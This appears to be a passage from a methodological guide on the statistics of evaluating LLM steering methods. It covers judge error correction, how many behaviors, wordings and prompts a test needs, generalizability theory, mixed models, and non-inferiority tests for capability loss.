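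Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can triple the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, on a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This turns answer noise, which repeated answers can average out, into item noise, which only more items can reduce. Wang saw the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed. Temperature zero makes sense if people will use the model that way, but not as a way to get by with fewer prompts.

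Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many prompts they process together, and a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of the two most probable words. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt at temperature zero, first alone and then in a batch of eight identical copies. The two outputs differed from the 58th token on.

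Such differences can add up in long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 points in the common 16-bit format BF16, but hardly varied in 32-bit. A comparison of two steering methods should at least use the same hardware and batch size for both.

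### Random and systematic errors in automated judges

A program can check a trivia answer against a key but can't determine whether praise for a user's poem is sycophantic, so researchers often use another language model as a judge for such questions. A judge makes random errors when its verdict on the same text changes from run to run, and systematic errors when it consistently favors certain kinds of text.

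In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. These rates are probably higher than in most tests, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The instability was concentrated in about half of the tasks.

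More items can make up for random errors, at a price. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of sycophantic answers (its sensitivity) and 90% of non-sycophantic ones (its specificity), whichever method produced them. The measured gap is then

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

In the worked example, the 5-point gap shrinks to 4 points, and the number of prompts needed rises from 1,070 to about 1,950.

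Systematic errors are worse, because they can differ between the methods. For example, method B might make the model warmer in tone, and the judge might sometimes mistake warmth for sycophancy. If the judge catches every sycophantic answer but also flags 2% of A's other answers and 10% of B's, the measured rates are 46.1% for A and 46.0% for B, and B's 5-point advantage almost disappears. Using more prompts would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one look better.

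Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, puts this into a formula. Leaving out two smaller interaction and noise terms, the error variance of a system's score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{item}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{judge}}}{n_{\text{judges}}}$$

The second term measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better, and it doesn't depend on the number of items. Anand estimated the terms from 350,000 judgments. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with one judge scoring answers from 0 to 5, increasing the number of items from 30 to 805 lowered the smallest significant difference only from 0.58 to 0.41 points. Those figures come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one. The six current models on the panel agreed with each other much more.

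Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, nearly eliminated the disagreement. But the judges favored whichever answer came first. The same answer won 8.6 points more often when shown first than when shown second. Researchers who use this format should show every pair in both orders. Adding judges can't remove a bias they all share.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement between a judge's repeated verdicts measures only the randomness of its output. Running the judge again therefore doesn't reveal systematic errors. Stored responses can hide even the randomness. In Anand's experiment, the service that ran the models at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges looked perfectly consistent.

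### Correcting a judge with human labels

Detecting systematic error requires people to label some of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to estimate a yes/no judge's sensitivity and specificity. Comparing two methods may require estimating the judge's error rates separately for each method.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a more general approach, prediction-powered inference. The judge scores all $N$ prompts, and people score a random subset of $N_{lab}$. In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's average difference plus a correction for the judge's average error:

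$$\widehat{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} D_i^{\text{judge}} + \frac{1}{N_{lab}}\sum_{\text{labeled}} \left(D_i^{\text{human}} - D_i^{\text{judge}}\right)$$

Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased yes/no judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) produced false positives about 37% of the time. With the corrected tests, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

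Arawjo also simulated a judge that favors long answers and used it to compare a standard prompt with one that made the writing plainer and shorter. The plainer version's true score was 1.5 points higher out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. Correcting the estimate with human labels for 15 items per version gave the plainer version a 1.43-point advantage, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

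The drawback is that the human labels largely determine the power of the test. Arawjo gives the number of human-labeled items that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{lab}}{1 - \rho^2(1 - N_{lab}/N)}$$

For a paired comparison, $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge differences. If 100 of the worked example's 1,070 prompts are labeled and $\rho^2$ is 0.6, well above the 0.4 that Arawjo considers the minimum for a useful judge, the effective sample size is about 220 and the minimum detectable effect is 11 points. Detecting the 5-point gap would take about 490 labeled prompts out of 5,000, with human verdicts on both methods' answers. Arawjo's recommended minimum of 30 labels keeps the correction reliable but is far too few to detect a gap of this size.

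### How many ratings per item

Human raters also disagree, so a study that relies on them must decide how many ratings to collect for each answer. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models using distributions fitted to human ratings of toxic and offensive posts. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, separating the models by mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's rating and the human one) took at least 25 ratings per item.

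That number doesn't apply to every test. Mean absolute error drops the sign of each item's error before averaging, so noise within items can't cancel across items. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings.

Positive and negative errors in the ratings can cancel in a difference between two sycophancy rates, because the difference is signed. If the number of ratings is fixed and new items are easy to obtain, the variance formula then gives the lowest variance with one rating per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with the finding that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

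## How many behaviors and prompt wordings are needed

The 1,070 prompts in the worked example can show only that method B reduces sycophancy more than method A. Researchers who study steering usually want to conclude that B is the better method, a claim that also covers behaviors they didn't test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that researchers often evaluate steering methods on only a few behaviors or small sets of tasks.

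### Behaviors as a sample

For a general claim, the tested behaviors are a sample from a larger population of behaviors, just as the prompts are a sample from a larger population of prompts. The true gap between A and B differs from one behavior to the next. Call the variance of these true gaps $T$, and call the variance of the paired difference $D$ among prompts for the same behavior $S$. With $J$ behaviors and $m$ prompts for each, the variance of the measured average gap is

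$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{T}{J} + \frac{S}{Jm}$$

Adding more prompts per behavior shrinks only the second term. If the claim is only about the $J$ named behaviors, the first term drops out, because a repeat of the test would use the same behaviors.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between behaviors, $T/(T+S)$. Putting both terms over $Jm$ gives $(mT + S)/(Jm)$, and $mT + S$ equals $(T + S) + (m-1)T$. Dividing by $T + S$ leaves

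$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{T+S}{Jm} \times \big[1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}\big]$$

The first factor is the variance that $Jm$ unrelated prompts would have. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which measures how much the variance grows because prompts are drawn in groups. It equals 1 if every behavior has a single prompt or if the gap is the same for all behaviors.

Even a small ICC can mean that the true gap varies widely across behaviors. Suppose the total variance is still 0.341, and assume an ICC of 0.05. Then $T$ is about 0.017, so the true gap has a standard deviation of 13 points across behaviors. If the true gaps are normally distributed around an average of 5 points, B is worse than A on about 35% of behaviors.

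A test of 20 behaviors with 51 prompts each (1,020 prompts) is large enough to detect an average gap of 5 points between two methods on those 20 behaviors. If the goal is to generalize to other behaviors, the test has a design effect of 3.5 and a standard error of 3.4 points, so its power to detect the same gap is only about 30%. Worse, an analysis that ignores the grouping of prompts by behavior would find a significant difference 29% of the time, instead of 5%, when the two methods are equally good on average over all behaviors. Kotawala corrected for the same kind of grouping in MMLU-Pro, where questions are grouped by subject, and two more neighboring pairs of models could no longer be distinguished statistically.

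### The ceiling on power

Adding more prompts per behavior can't reduce the variance below $T/J$. With 20 behaviors, the standard error therefore stays above 2.9 points and the minimum detectable effect stays above 8.2 points. Power to detect a 5-point gap levels off at about 40%.

Power has the same limit in psychology experiments where a sample of participants responds to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. Recruiting more participants raises power only toward a maximum that depends on the stimuli, and that maximum can be low when there are few of them. A replication that uses the same stimuli also keeps whatever was peculiar about them. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them.

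Medical researchers meet the ceiling in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick check for whether the number of groups is sufficient. In the notation used here, it is

$$J > n \times \text{ICC}$$

where $n$ is the number of items that the test would need without grouping. Their trials have separate groups in each arm, while A and B share the same behaviors, so here $J$ counts all the behaviors and the ICC refers to the paired differences. For the worked example, $1{,}070 \times 0.05$ is 53.5, so detecting a 5-point gap takes at least 54 behaviors. If the check succeeds, the number of prompts per behavior is

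$$m = \frac{n(1-\text{ICC})}{J - n \times \text{ICC}}$$

| Behaviors | Prompts per behavior | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | about 1,900 | about 103,000 |
| 60 | 156 | 9,360 |
| 75 | 48 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 200 | 7 | 1,400 |
| 1,070 | 1 | 1,070 |

The design in the first row is feasible only in theory. Increasing the number of behaviors from 54 to 60 cuts the number of prompts needed by more than 90%, and a design with 100 behaviors needs only 22 prompts per behavior.

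A new behavior costs more than a new prompt, though, because the team has to define it, build a steering vector for it under each method and check that the judge can recognize it. The trade-off has the same form as the one between items and repeated answers:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{S}{T} \times \frac{\text{cost of a behavior}}{\text{cost of a prompt}}}$$

With an ICC of 0.05, $S/T$ is 19. If adding a behavior takes as much work as adding 25 prompts, the design that takes the least work has about 22 prompts per behavior, as in the row with 100 behaviors. If adding a behavior takes as much work as adding 100 prompts, that design has 77 behaviors with 44 prompts each.

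The minimum number of behaviors depends heavily on the ICC. It is 11 at an ICC of 0.01 and 107 at 0.10. Hemming and colleagues describe a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers that had 20 midwifery teams in each arm and needed 385 women per arm before allowing for grouping by team. Similar trials had found ICCs from 0.005 to 0.07. At 0.005, 22 women per team would have been enough, but at 0.07, no number of women per team would have been. Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage lowering the assumed ICC until the design looks feasible. The alternatives are to accept less power, aim to detect a larger effect or, in a steering test, claim less.

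A test with few behaviors needs one more correction. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, which assumes that the researcher knows the variance. When the researcher estimates the variance between behaviors from $J$ averages, the multipliers should come from the $t$ distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. *Reconciling research and implementation in micro health insurance experiments in India*, a trial protocol, uses $t$ values this way to calculate its minimum detectable effect. In the worked example, the correction raises the smallest detectable gap from 8.2 to 8.6 points for 20 behaviors, and from 16 to 22 points for five. The minimum number of behaviors needed to detect a 5-point gap rises from 54 to 56.

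### How much steering effects vary

It is unclear whether an ICC of 0.05 is realistic, because the formula needs the variance across behaviors of the gap between two steering methods, and nobody seems to have published it. There is good evidence on a related question, how much the effect of a single method varies.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues ran the first large study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets that each covered a different behavior. Every item was a multiple-choice question with one answer that showed the behavior and one that didn't. The score was the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and measured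 how steeply the score rose with strength. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that steering toward the behavior made the model less likely to show it on those inputs.

The answer format was part of the explanation. The vectors often worked better when the target answer was labeled "A" rather than "B", or the reverse, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. A test that always put the target answer in the same position could therefore make a vector look much better or worse than it is.

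*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviors in Llama 2 7B. The vectors were built from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Each combination of behavior and prompt type had 250 training items and 500 test items. Vectors from all seven types shifted the average score in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of test items, depending on the prompt type, shifted in the opposite direction. For individual behaviors, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

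These two ranges belong to different terms of the variance. Logits involve no random sampling, so the items that moved the wrong way reflect real differences between items. Those differences belong to $S$, and more prompts can average them out. They also matter for item response theory. Across behaviors, the share of items that moved the wrong way ranges from 3% to 50%, and at 50% steering moves as many items the wrong way as the right way. This variation between behaviors belongs to $T$, and testing 500 items per behavior does not reduce it.

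In a master's thesis on the same 36 behaviors and the same model, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found two properties of the training data that predict how well a behavior responds to steering. The first is directional agreement. The vector works well when the activation differences from the separate training pairs all point in roughly the same direction, but not when they are scattered. The second is separability, the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer divided by their typical spread. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors. If so, the variation between behaviors comes from the method itself, and a better test won't remove it.

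With a larger set of behaviors, Bas and Novak (2025) found instead that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories, with 1,000 evaluation prompts for each, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-text answers from 0 to 100.

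This is weaker evidence against Braun than it would seem from the test's 50,000 answers, because a correlation across behaviors has a sample size equal to the number of behaviors, which was 50. The correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, and the design had 80% power only for a correlation of roughly 0.39 or stronger. Bas and Novak also measured a raw difference, while Braun divided the difference by the spread. Separability may therefore still help predict which behaviors a vector can steer, at least in multiple-choice tests.

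The same study's comparison of steering and prompting is closer to the worked example, because it compares two methods across many behaviors. For prompting, Bas and Novak told the same model to adopt the trait.

| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
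| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering would look slightly better than prompting in a paper that tested only personality traits, and far worse in one that tested only public figures. The four differences have a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with the 13 assumed in the worked example, so detecting an average gap of 5 points would take at least 125 behaviors. Two steering methods probably resemble each other more than steering resembles prompting, so 0.05 may be about right for them. It could also be too low, and a team should not plan on a smaller value without a pilot.

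Studies disagree even on which categories of behavior are easiest to steer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) crossed 150 concepts with 50 prompts on three small models and found that simple concepts, such as emoji use and punctuation, had clearly the lowest success rates. But when Bas and Novak searched for the best steering strength, style cues were among the categories with the highest peak scores. Researchers therefore can't yet assume that results from a few "typical" behaviors will hold for others.

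The choice of behaviors also affects whether studies provide independent evidence. Tan and colleagues drew nearly all their behaviors from one collection of model-written questions, and Braun and colleagues reused that collection and one of the first study's two models. Their agreement is reassuring about the measurements but provides little evidence about behaviors outside the collection.

### Prompt wordings

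Each behavior also has to be tested with some particular wording. In the worked example, the user objects with a scripted line such as "Are you sure?", and a different line might produce a different gap between A and B. If all the prompts share one line, they also form a single group by wording, so the test has a sample of only one wording.

Wording affects the comparison only when it changes one method's rate more than the other's. If a blunter objection makes the model give in 10 points more often under both methods, the gap stays the same. Suppose the gap on sycophancy has a standard deviation of 3 points across reasonable wordings, a variance of 0.0009. With $w$ wordings spread evenly over $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimated gap is about $0.0009/w + 0.341/n$. A test with one wording then can't detect a gap below 8.4 points in sycophancy in general, however many prompts it uses.

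| Wordings | Prompts needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no number is enough |
| 3 | about 18,100 |
| 5 | about 2,460 |
| 10 | about 1,490 |
| 20 | about 1,250 |

With so few wordings, the $t$ correction would further raise the values in the first rows. Using ten wordings takes little extra work and doesn't require ten times as many answers, because each prompt needs only one of them.

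The 3 points are invented, but there is evidence that steering depends on wording. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The vectors still worked reasonably well, but less well on average than on the original prompts, and for several behaviors they worked poorly. Braun and colleagues instead varied the wording of only the training prompts, and no type of prompt was clearly better than the others. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions but had similar effects. If the number of wordings is limited, it therefore seems better to vary the test prompts than the prompts used to build the vector.

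The training sample can also add noise. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 training examples varied enough to hide any difference between prompt types. In Braun's thesis, about 150 examples were enough for a stable vector on most behaviors. If a team builds A's and B's vectors from 20 examples each, part of the measured gap will come from which examples were sampled, and adding test prompts will not remove it.

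### Dividing a budget with generalizability theory

Behaviors, wordings and models are samples of the conditions under which the comparison should hold. Generalizability theory is a set of methods for measuring how much each contributes to the error, so researchers can decide where to spend their money. It comes from educational testing, where a pupil's grade depends partly on the choice of questions and examiners.

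Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a tutorial for language models used as judges. The researcher first names the object of measurement (the things to tell apart) and the facets (the conditions to generalize over). In Kishore's example the objects are 120 short texts by learners of English, and the facets are the wording of the judge's instructions, the judge model and the run. A first study has every judge rate every text under every wording, several times over, and splits the variance of the ratings into a part for each facet and each combination of facets. The second step is pure arithmetic. For $n_q$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the error in the ranking of the texts has variance

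$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

$p$ stands for the texts, $q$ for the wordings and $m$ for the models, so $\sigma^2_{pm}$ measures how much the ranking of the texts differs between judge models. A judge that gives uniformly lower scores doesn't change the ranking, so it adds nothing to this error. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the variance of the true differences between texts divided by the sum of that variance and the error.

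| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In Kishore's data, repeated runs with one model and one wording had a typical reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for generalizing to other models and wordings. Kishore generated the data artificially, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

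For a steering comparison the objects are the methods. With only two of them the coefficient itself is of little use, because two methods can't show how much methods in general differ. The error variance is what a power calculation needs. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$, and the earlier formula extends in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gap}) \approx \frac{T}{J} + \frac{W}{w} + \frac{M}{k} + \frac{R}{N}$$

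$W$ and $M$ are the variances of the true gap across wordings and across models, $k$ is the number of models, and $R/N$ is the remaining noise over all $N$ prompts. The full version also has terms for combinations of facets. The next part of the budget should go toward reducing the largest term.

The model term $M$ may be large. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviors tended to be steerable in both of their models, which suggests a small $M$, but two models are a very small sample. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement, while some got worse. A team with only one model can still run a valid test if it limits its claim to that model. Similarly, Kishore finds that treating the three judge models as the only ones of interest raises the coefficient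 of the largest design from 0.93 to 0.98, but limits the claim to those judges.

The best real data on dividing a testing budget come from evaluations of AI agents. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 benchmarks that run each model through a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. They estimated that adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and different scaffolds favored different models. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

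Hardy and colleagues also prove that spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks always helps if models differ in which benchmarks suit them. The formula for behaviors shows why. With $Jm$ fixed, $S/(Jm)$ stays the same, while $T/J$ falls as $J$ grows. The proof assumes that a new benchmark costs nothing to set up and is as informative as the old ones, so in practice the cost formula above is still needed to choose the number of benchmarks.

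Estimates of generalizability coefficients can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The data are therefore compatible with a score that is worthless for ranking models and with one that is quite good. The interval was this wide despite the number of answers because there were only six models and four benchmarks.

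The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in Gringras's data, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Neither figure measures how stable the ranking of models is, since a hard benchmark can lower every model's score equally. More worryingly, a scaffold that splits a question among several calls to the model had opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so an average over models would have hidden almost all of the effect.

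### Mixed models and simulated power

Real tests rarely have the tidy structure that these formulas assume. Behaviors have unequal numbers of prompts, some answers are missing, and yes/no scores don't follow a bell curve. A mixed model can handle all of this in one analysis. For the worked example, it could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + u_j + v_j B + r_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance of an answer that shows behavior $j$ on prompt $i$, and $B$ is 1 for method B and 0 for method A. The fixed effect $\beta_1$ is the difference between the methods on a typical behavior. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from bell curves: $u_j$ makes some behaviors more common than others, $r_i$ does the same for prompts, and $v_j$ lets the gap between the methods vary across behaviors.

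Everything in this section depends on $v_j$, which plays the role of $T$. Including $u_j$ but forgetting $v_j$ is an easy mistake. It amounts to assuming that the gap is identical for every behavior, and it makes the confidence interval too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) finds that a mixed model can change which rankings of six models are believable, but only with the right random effects, and it illustrates this condition with its own first attempt.

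If every behavior has the same number of prompts, researchers can average the paired differences for each behavior and run a $t$-test on the $J$ averages. This analysis is much simpler than the mixed model and gives nearly the same result, so it is a useful check. Any large disagreement between the two needs an explanation.

The power of a mixed model usually has no formula, so researchers estimate it by simulation, much as they would for McNemar's test, except that each simulated test first draws a true gap for every behavior. For the worked example, the gaps for 100 behaviors would come from a bell curve with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 13, and both methods would then produce yes/no answers on 22 prompts for each behavior. The power should be near 80%. The researcher can then check how the power changes if a fifth of the behaviors turn out to be unusable, or if the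 standard deviation is 20 points. The model's coefficients are on the log-odds scale, so the simulation has to convert them to percentage points before comparing them with the 5-point target.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, writes that the NIST report on statistical models for AI evaluation, AI 800-3, recommends this pairing of mixed models and simulated power. NIST's announcement of the report calls mixed models "one promising approach" but does not mention power simulation. The case for simulating power does not depend on NIST's recommendation, however. In NIST's data on 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but required extra assumptions about the questions.

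The first version of Żatuchin's study of the brands that language models recommend advised a fixed number of repeated queries, based on a reliability analysis. Żatuchin withdrew the advice after finding that the variances in that analysis came from a synthetic data generator in the code. With real data, the reliability of five runs was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question. Much of that difference is expected, because five versions of one question differ little, which leaves little variation for the runs to detect. Researchers therefore can't use a reliability coefficient from one set of items to choose the sample size for another.

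Estimating the variance between behaviors, $T$, requires a pilot on the behaviors and methods in question, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. Even with unlimited prompts, a pilot with ten behaviors gives a 95% interval for $T$ that runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. For an estimate of 0.017, the required minimum could be anywhere from about 26 to 178 behaviors, so a team that can run only one simulation should use a value from the upper part of the interval for $T$.

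## Showing that an intervention has not damaged capability

A steering paper usually claims that the intervention changed the targeted behavior and that it left the model's other abilities intact. An ordinary significance test suits the first claim. Finding no significant drop on a capability benchmark doesn't establish the second, though researchers often treat it as if it did.

### Why a non-significant drop proves little

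Suppose a model's true accuracy on capability questions is 70%, and steering lowers it to 65%. Researchers ask both versions the same 100 questions. Mild steering leaves most answers unchanged, so assume the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then about 3 points, and the test misses the 5-point loss 61% of the time. With 50 questions, it misses the loss 78% of the time, so a team that tests less is more likely to find "no significant damage" when the damage is real.

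*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to claims that compressing a model barely reduces its accuracy. A small enough evaluation can't detect any difference, so finding none is not evidence that none exists.

Sometimes the data even suggest damage. Panickssery and colleagues did not consider a five-point MMLU drop significant, but if the steered and unsteered scores on the 570 questions had a correlation above 0.25, the drop is at least two standard errors and the loss is probably real.

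### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest loss that still counts as acceptable. The test then assumes that the true loss is at least that large and asks whether the data rule this out. With a one-sided 5% error rate, they do if

$$\text{measured loss} + 1.645 \times SE < \text{margin}$$

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies entirely above minus the margin. (The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% on each side, and only one side matters here.) The number of questions needed for 80% power is

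$$n = (1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{(\text{margin} - \text{true loss})^2}$$

If accuracy is 70% both before and after steering and the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the paired difference is $2 \times 0.21 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.084$. A 2-point margin then requires about 1,300 questions, and a 1-point margin requires about 5,200.

| Questions | 95% interval around the measured change | Smallest margin with 80% power |
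|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.0 points | 10.2 points |
| 100 | ±5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 500 | ±2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,300 | ±1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,200 | ±0.8 points | 1.0 point |

These figures assume that steering does no damage. If the true loss is 1 point, showing that it is below 2 points also takes about 5,200 questions, because only 1 point separates the true loss from the margin. Stronger steering changes more answers and so lowers the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, showing that the loss is below 2 points takes about 3,200 questions, even if steering does no damage.

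An equivalence test also rules out gains larger than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, and to pass, the whole 90% interval must lie within the margin on both sides. If there is no true change, the test needs about 1,800 questions for a 2-point margin. It suits outcomes where a shift in either direction is unwelcome, such as a model's political views. For accuracy, a non-inferiority test is usually enough.

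With a 2-point margin, results from the worked example would read as follows:

| Questions | Measured change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | −4.8 to +4.8 | Nothing settled |
| 1,300 | −0.3 | −1.6 to +1.0 | Any loss is acceptable |
| 1,300 | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | A loss is likely and may exceed the margin |
| 5,200 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | A real but acceptable loss |
| 1,300 | −3.5 | −4.8 to −2.2 | Unacceptable damage |

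A loss can be both statistically significant and small enough to accept, as in the fourth row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages. However, no difference exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

All of this requires the score on each question, matched across the two versions of the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) based an equivalence claim on three run averages, although the experiment had covered 5,000 questions. The researchers had kept the individual results but not linked them across conditions, so they couldn't run the stronger paired test.

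### Choosing the margin

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

The choice of margin therefore needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar scores were equivalent, because the gap between them and a separate high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Rater disagreement seems the better reason,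 because a standard deviation describes how much scores vary and has little to do with how much loss users would mind.

For steering, the obvious way to judge a margin is to compare it with what the intervention achieves. NOLLI's 10-point margin would be far too large in the worked example, where method B's whole advantage over method A is 5 points of sycophancy. The margin can also be compared with the loss from the best alternative. If a prompt produces the same behavior and lowers accuracy by 1 point, a steering method that may lower it by 3 points is hard to recommend.

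Researchers should also set the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick one that the interval fits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, preregistered a margin of 7.5 points and found a 90% interval of −2.3 to +4.4. It also notes that a non-significant McNemar's test with about 60 discordant pairs is not an equivalence test. *PRISM* (2026), which studies activation interventions in models that call software tools, adopted a 7-point margin after the results were in, at a reviewer's suggestion. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory.

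### Damage that an average hides

A model can lose an ability completely and still pass a strict test of average accuracy. Suppose 1% of the questions test one rare task, and steering reduces accuracy on that task from 70% to zero. The overall score falls by 0.7 points, which is within a 1-point margin. A 30-point loss in one of MMLU's 57 subjects lowers the average over subjects by about half a point.

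Looking at each subject separately solves the problem only if the test is much larger. With 1,300 questions spread over 57 subjects, each subject has about 23, and its 95% interval is roughly ±12 points. Showing that no subject dropped by more than 2 points would take about 74,000 questions. A more realistic plan is to choose the few abilities that matter most for the model's intended use and allow a wider margin for each. A 5-point margin takes about 210 questions per ability. For an edited model, facts closely related to the edited one should have their own test for the same reason.

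Gains on some questions can also hide losses on others. In the worked example, accuracy stays at 70% even though 8.4% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the newly wrong answers are mostly in medicine and the newly right ones mostly in history, a doctor using the model would get more wrong answers despite the stable average.

### Control and capability at the same strength

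Stronger steering usually changes the target behavior more and does more damage, so researchers should measure both effects at the same strength, layer and other settings, ideally at several strengths. Suppose a vector reduces sycophancy by 5 points and accuracy by 1 point at low strength, but reduces sycophancy by 15 points and accuracy by 8 at high strength. A paper that reports the 15-point drop in sycophancy with the 1-point drop in accuracy would combine results from different settings, and neither setting produces both.

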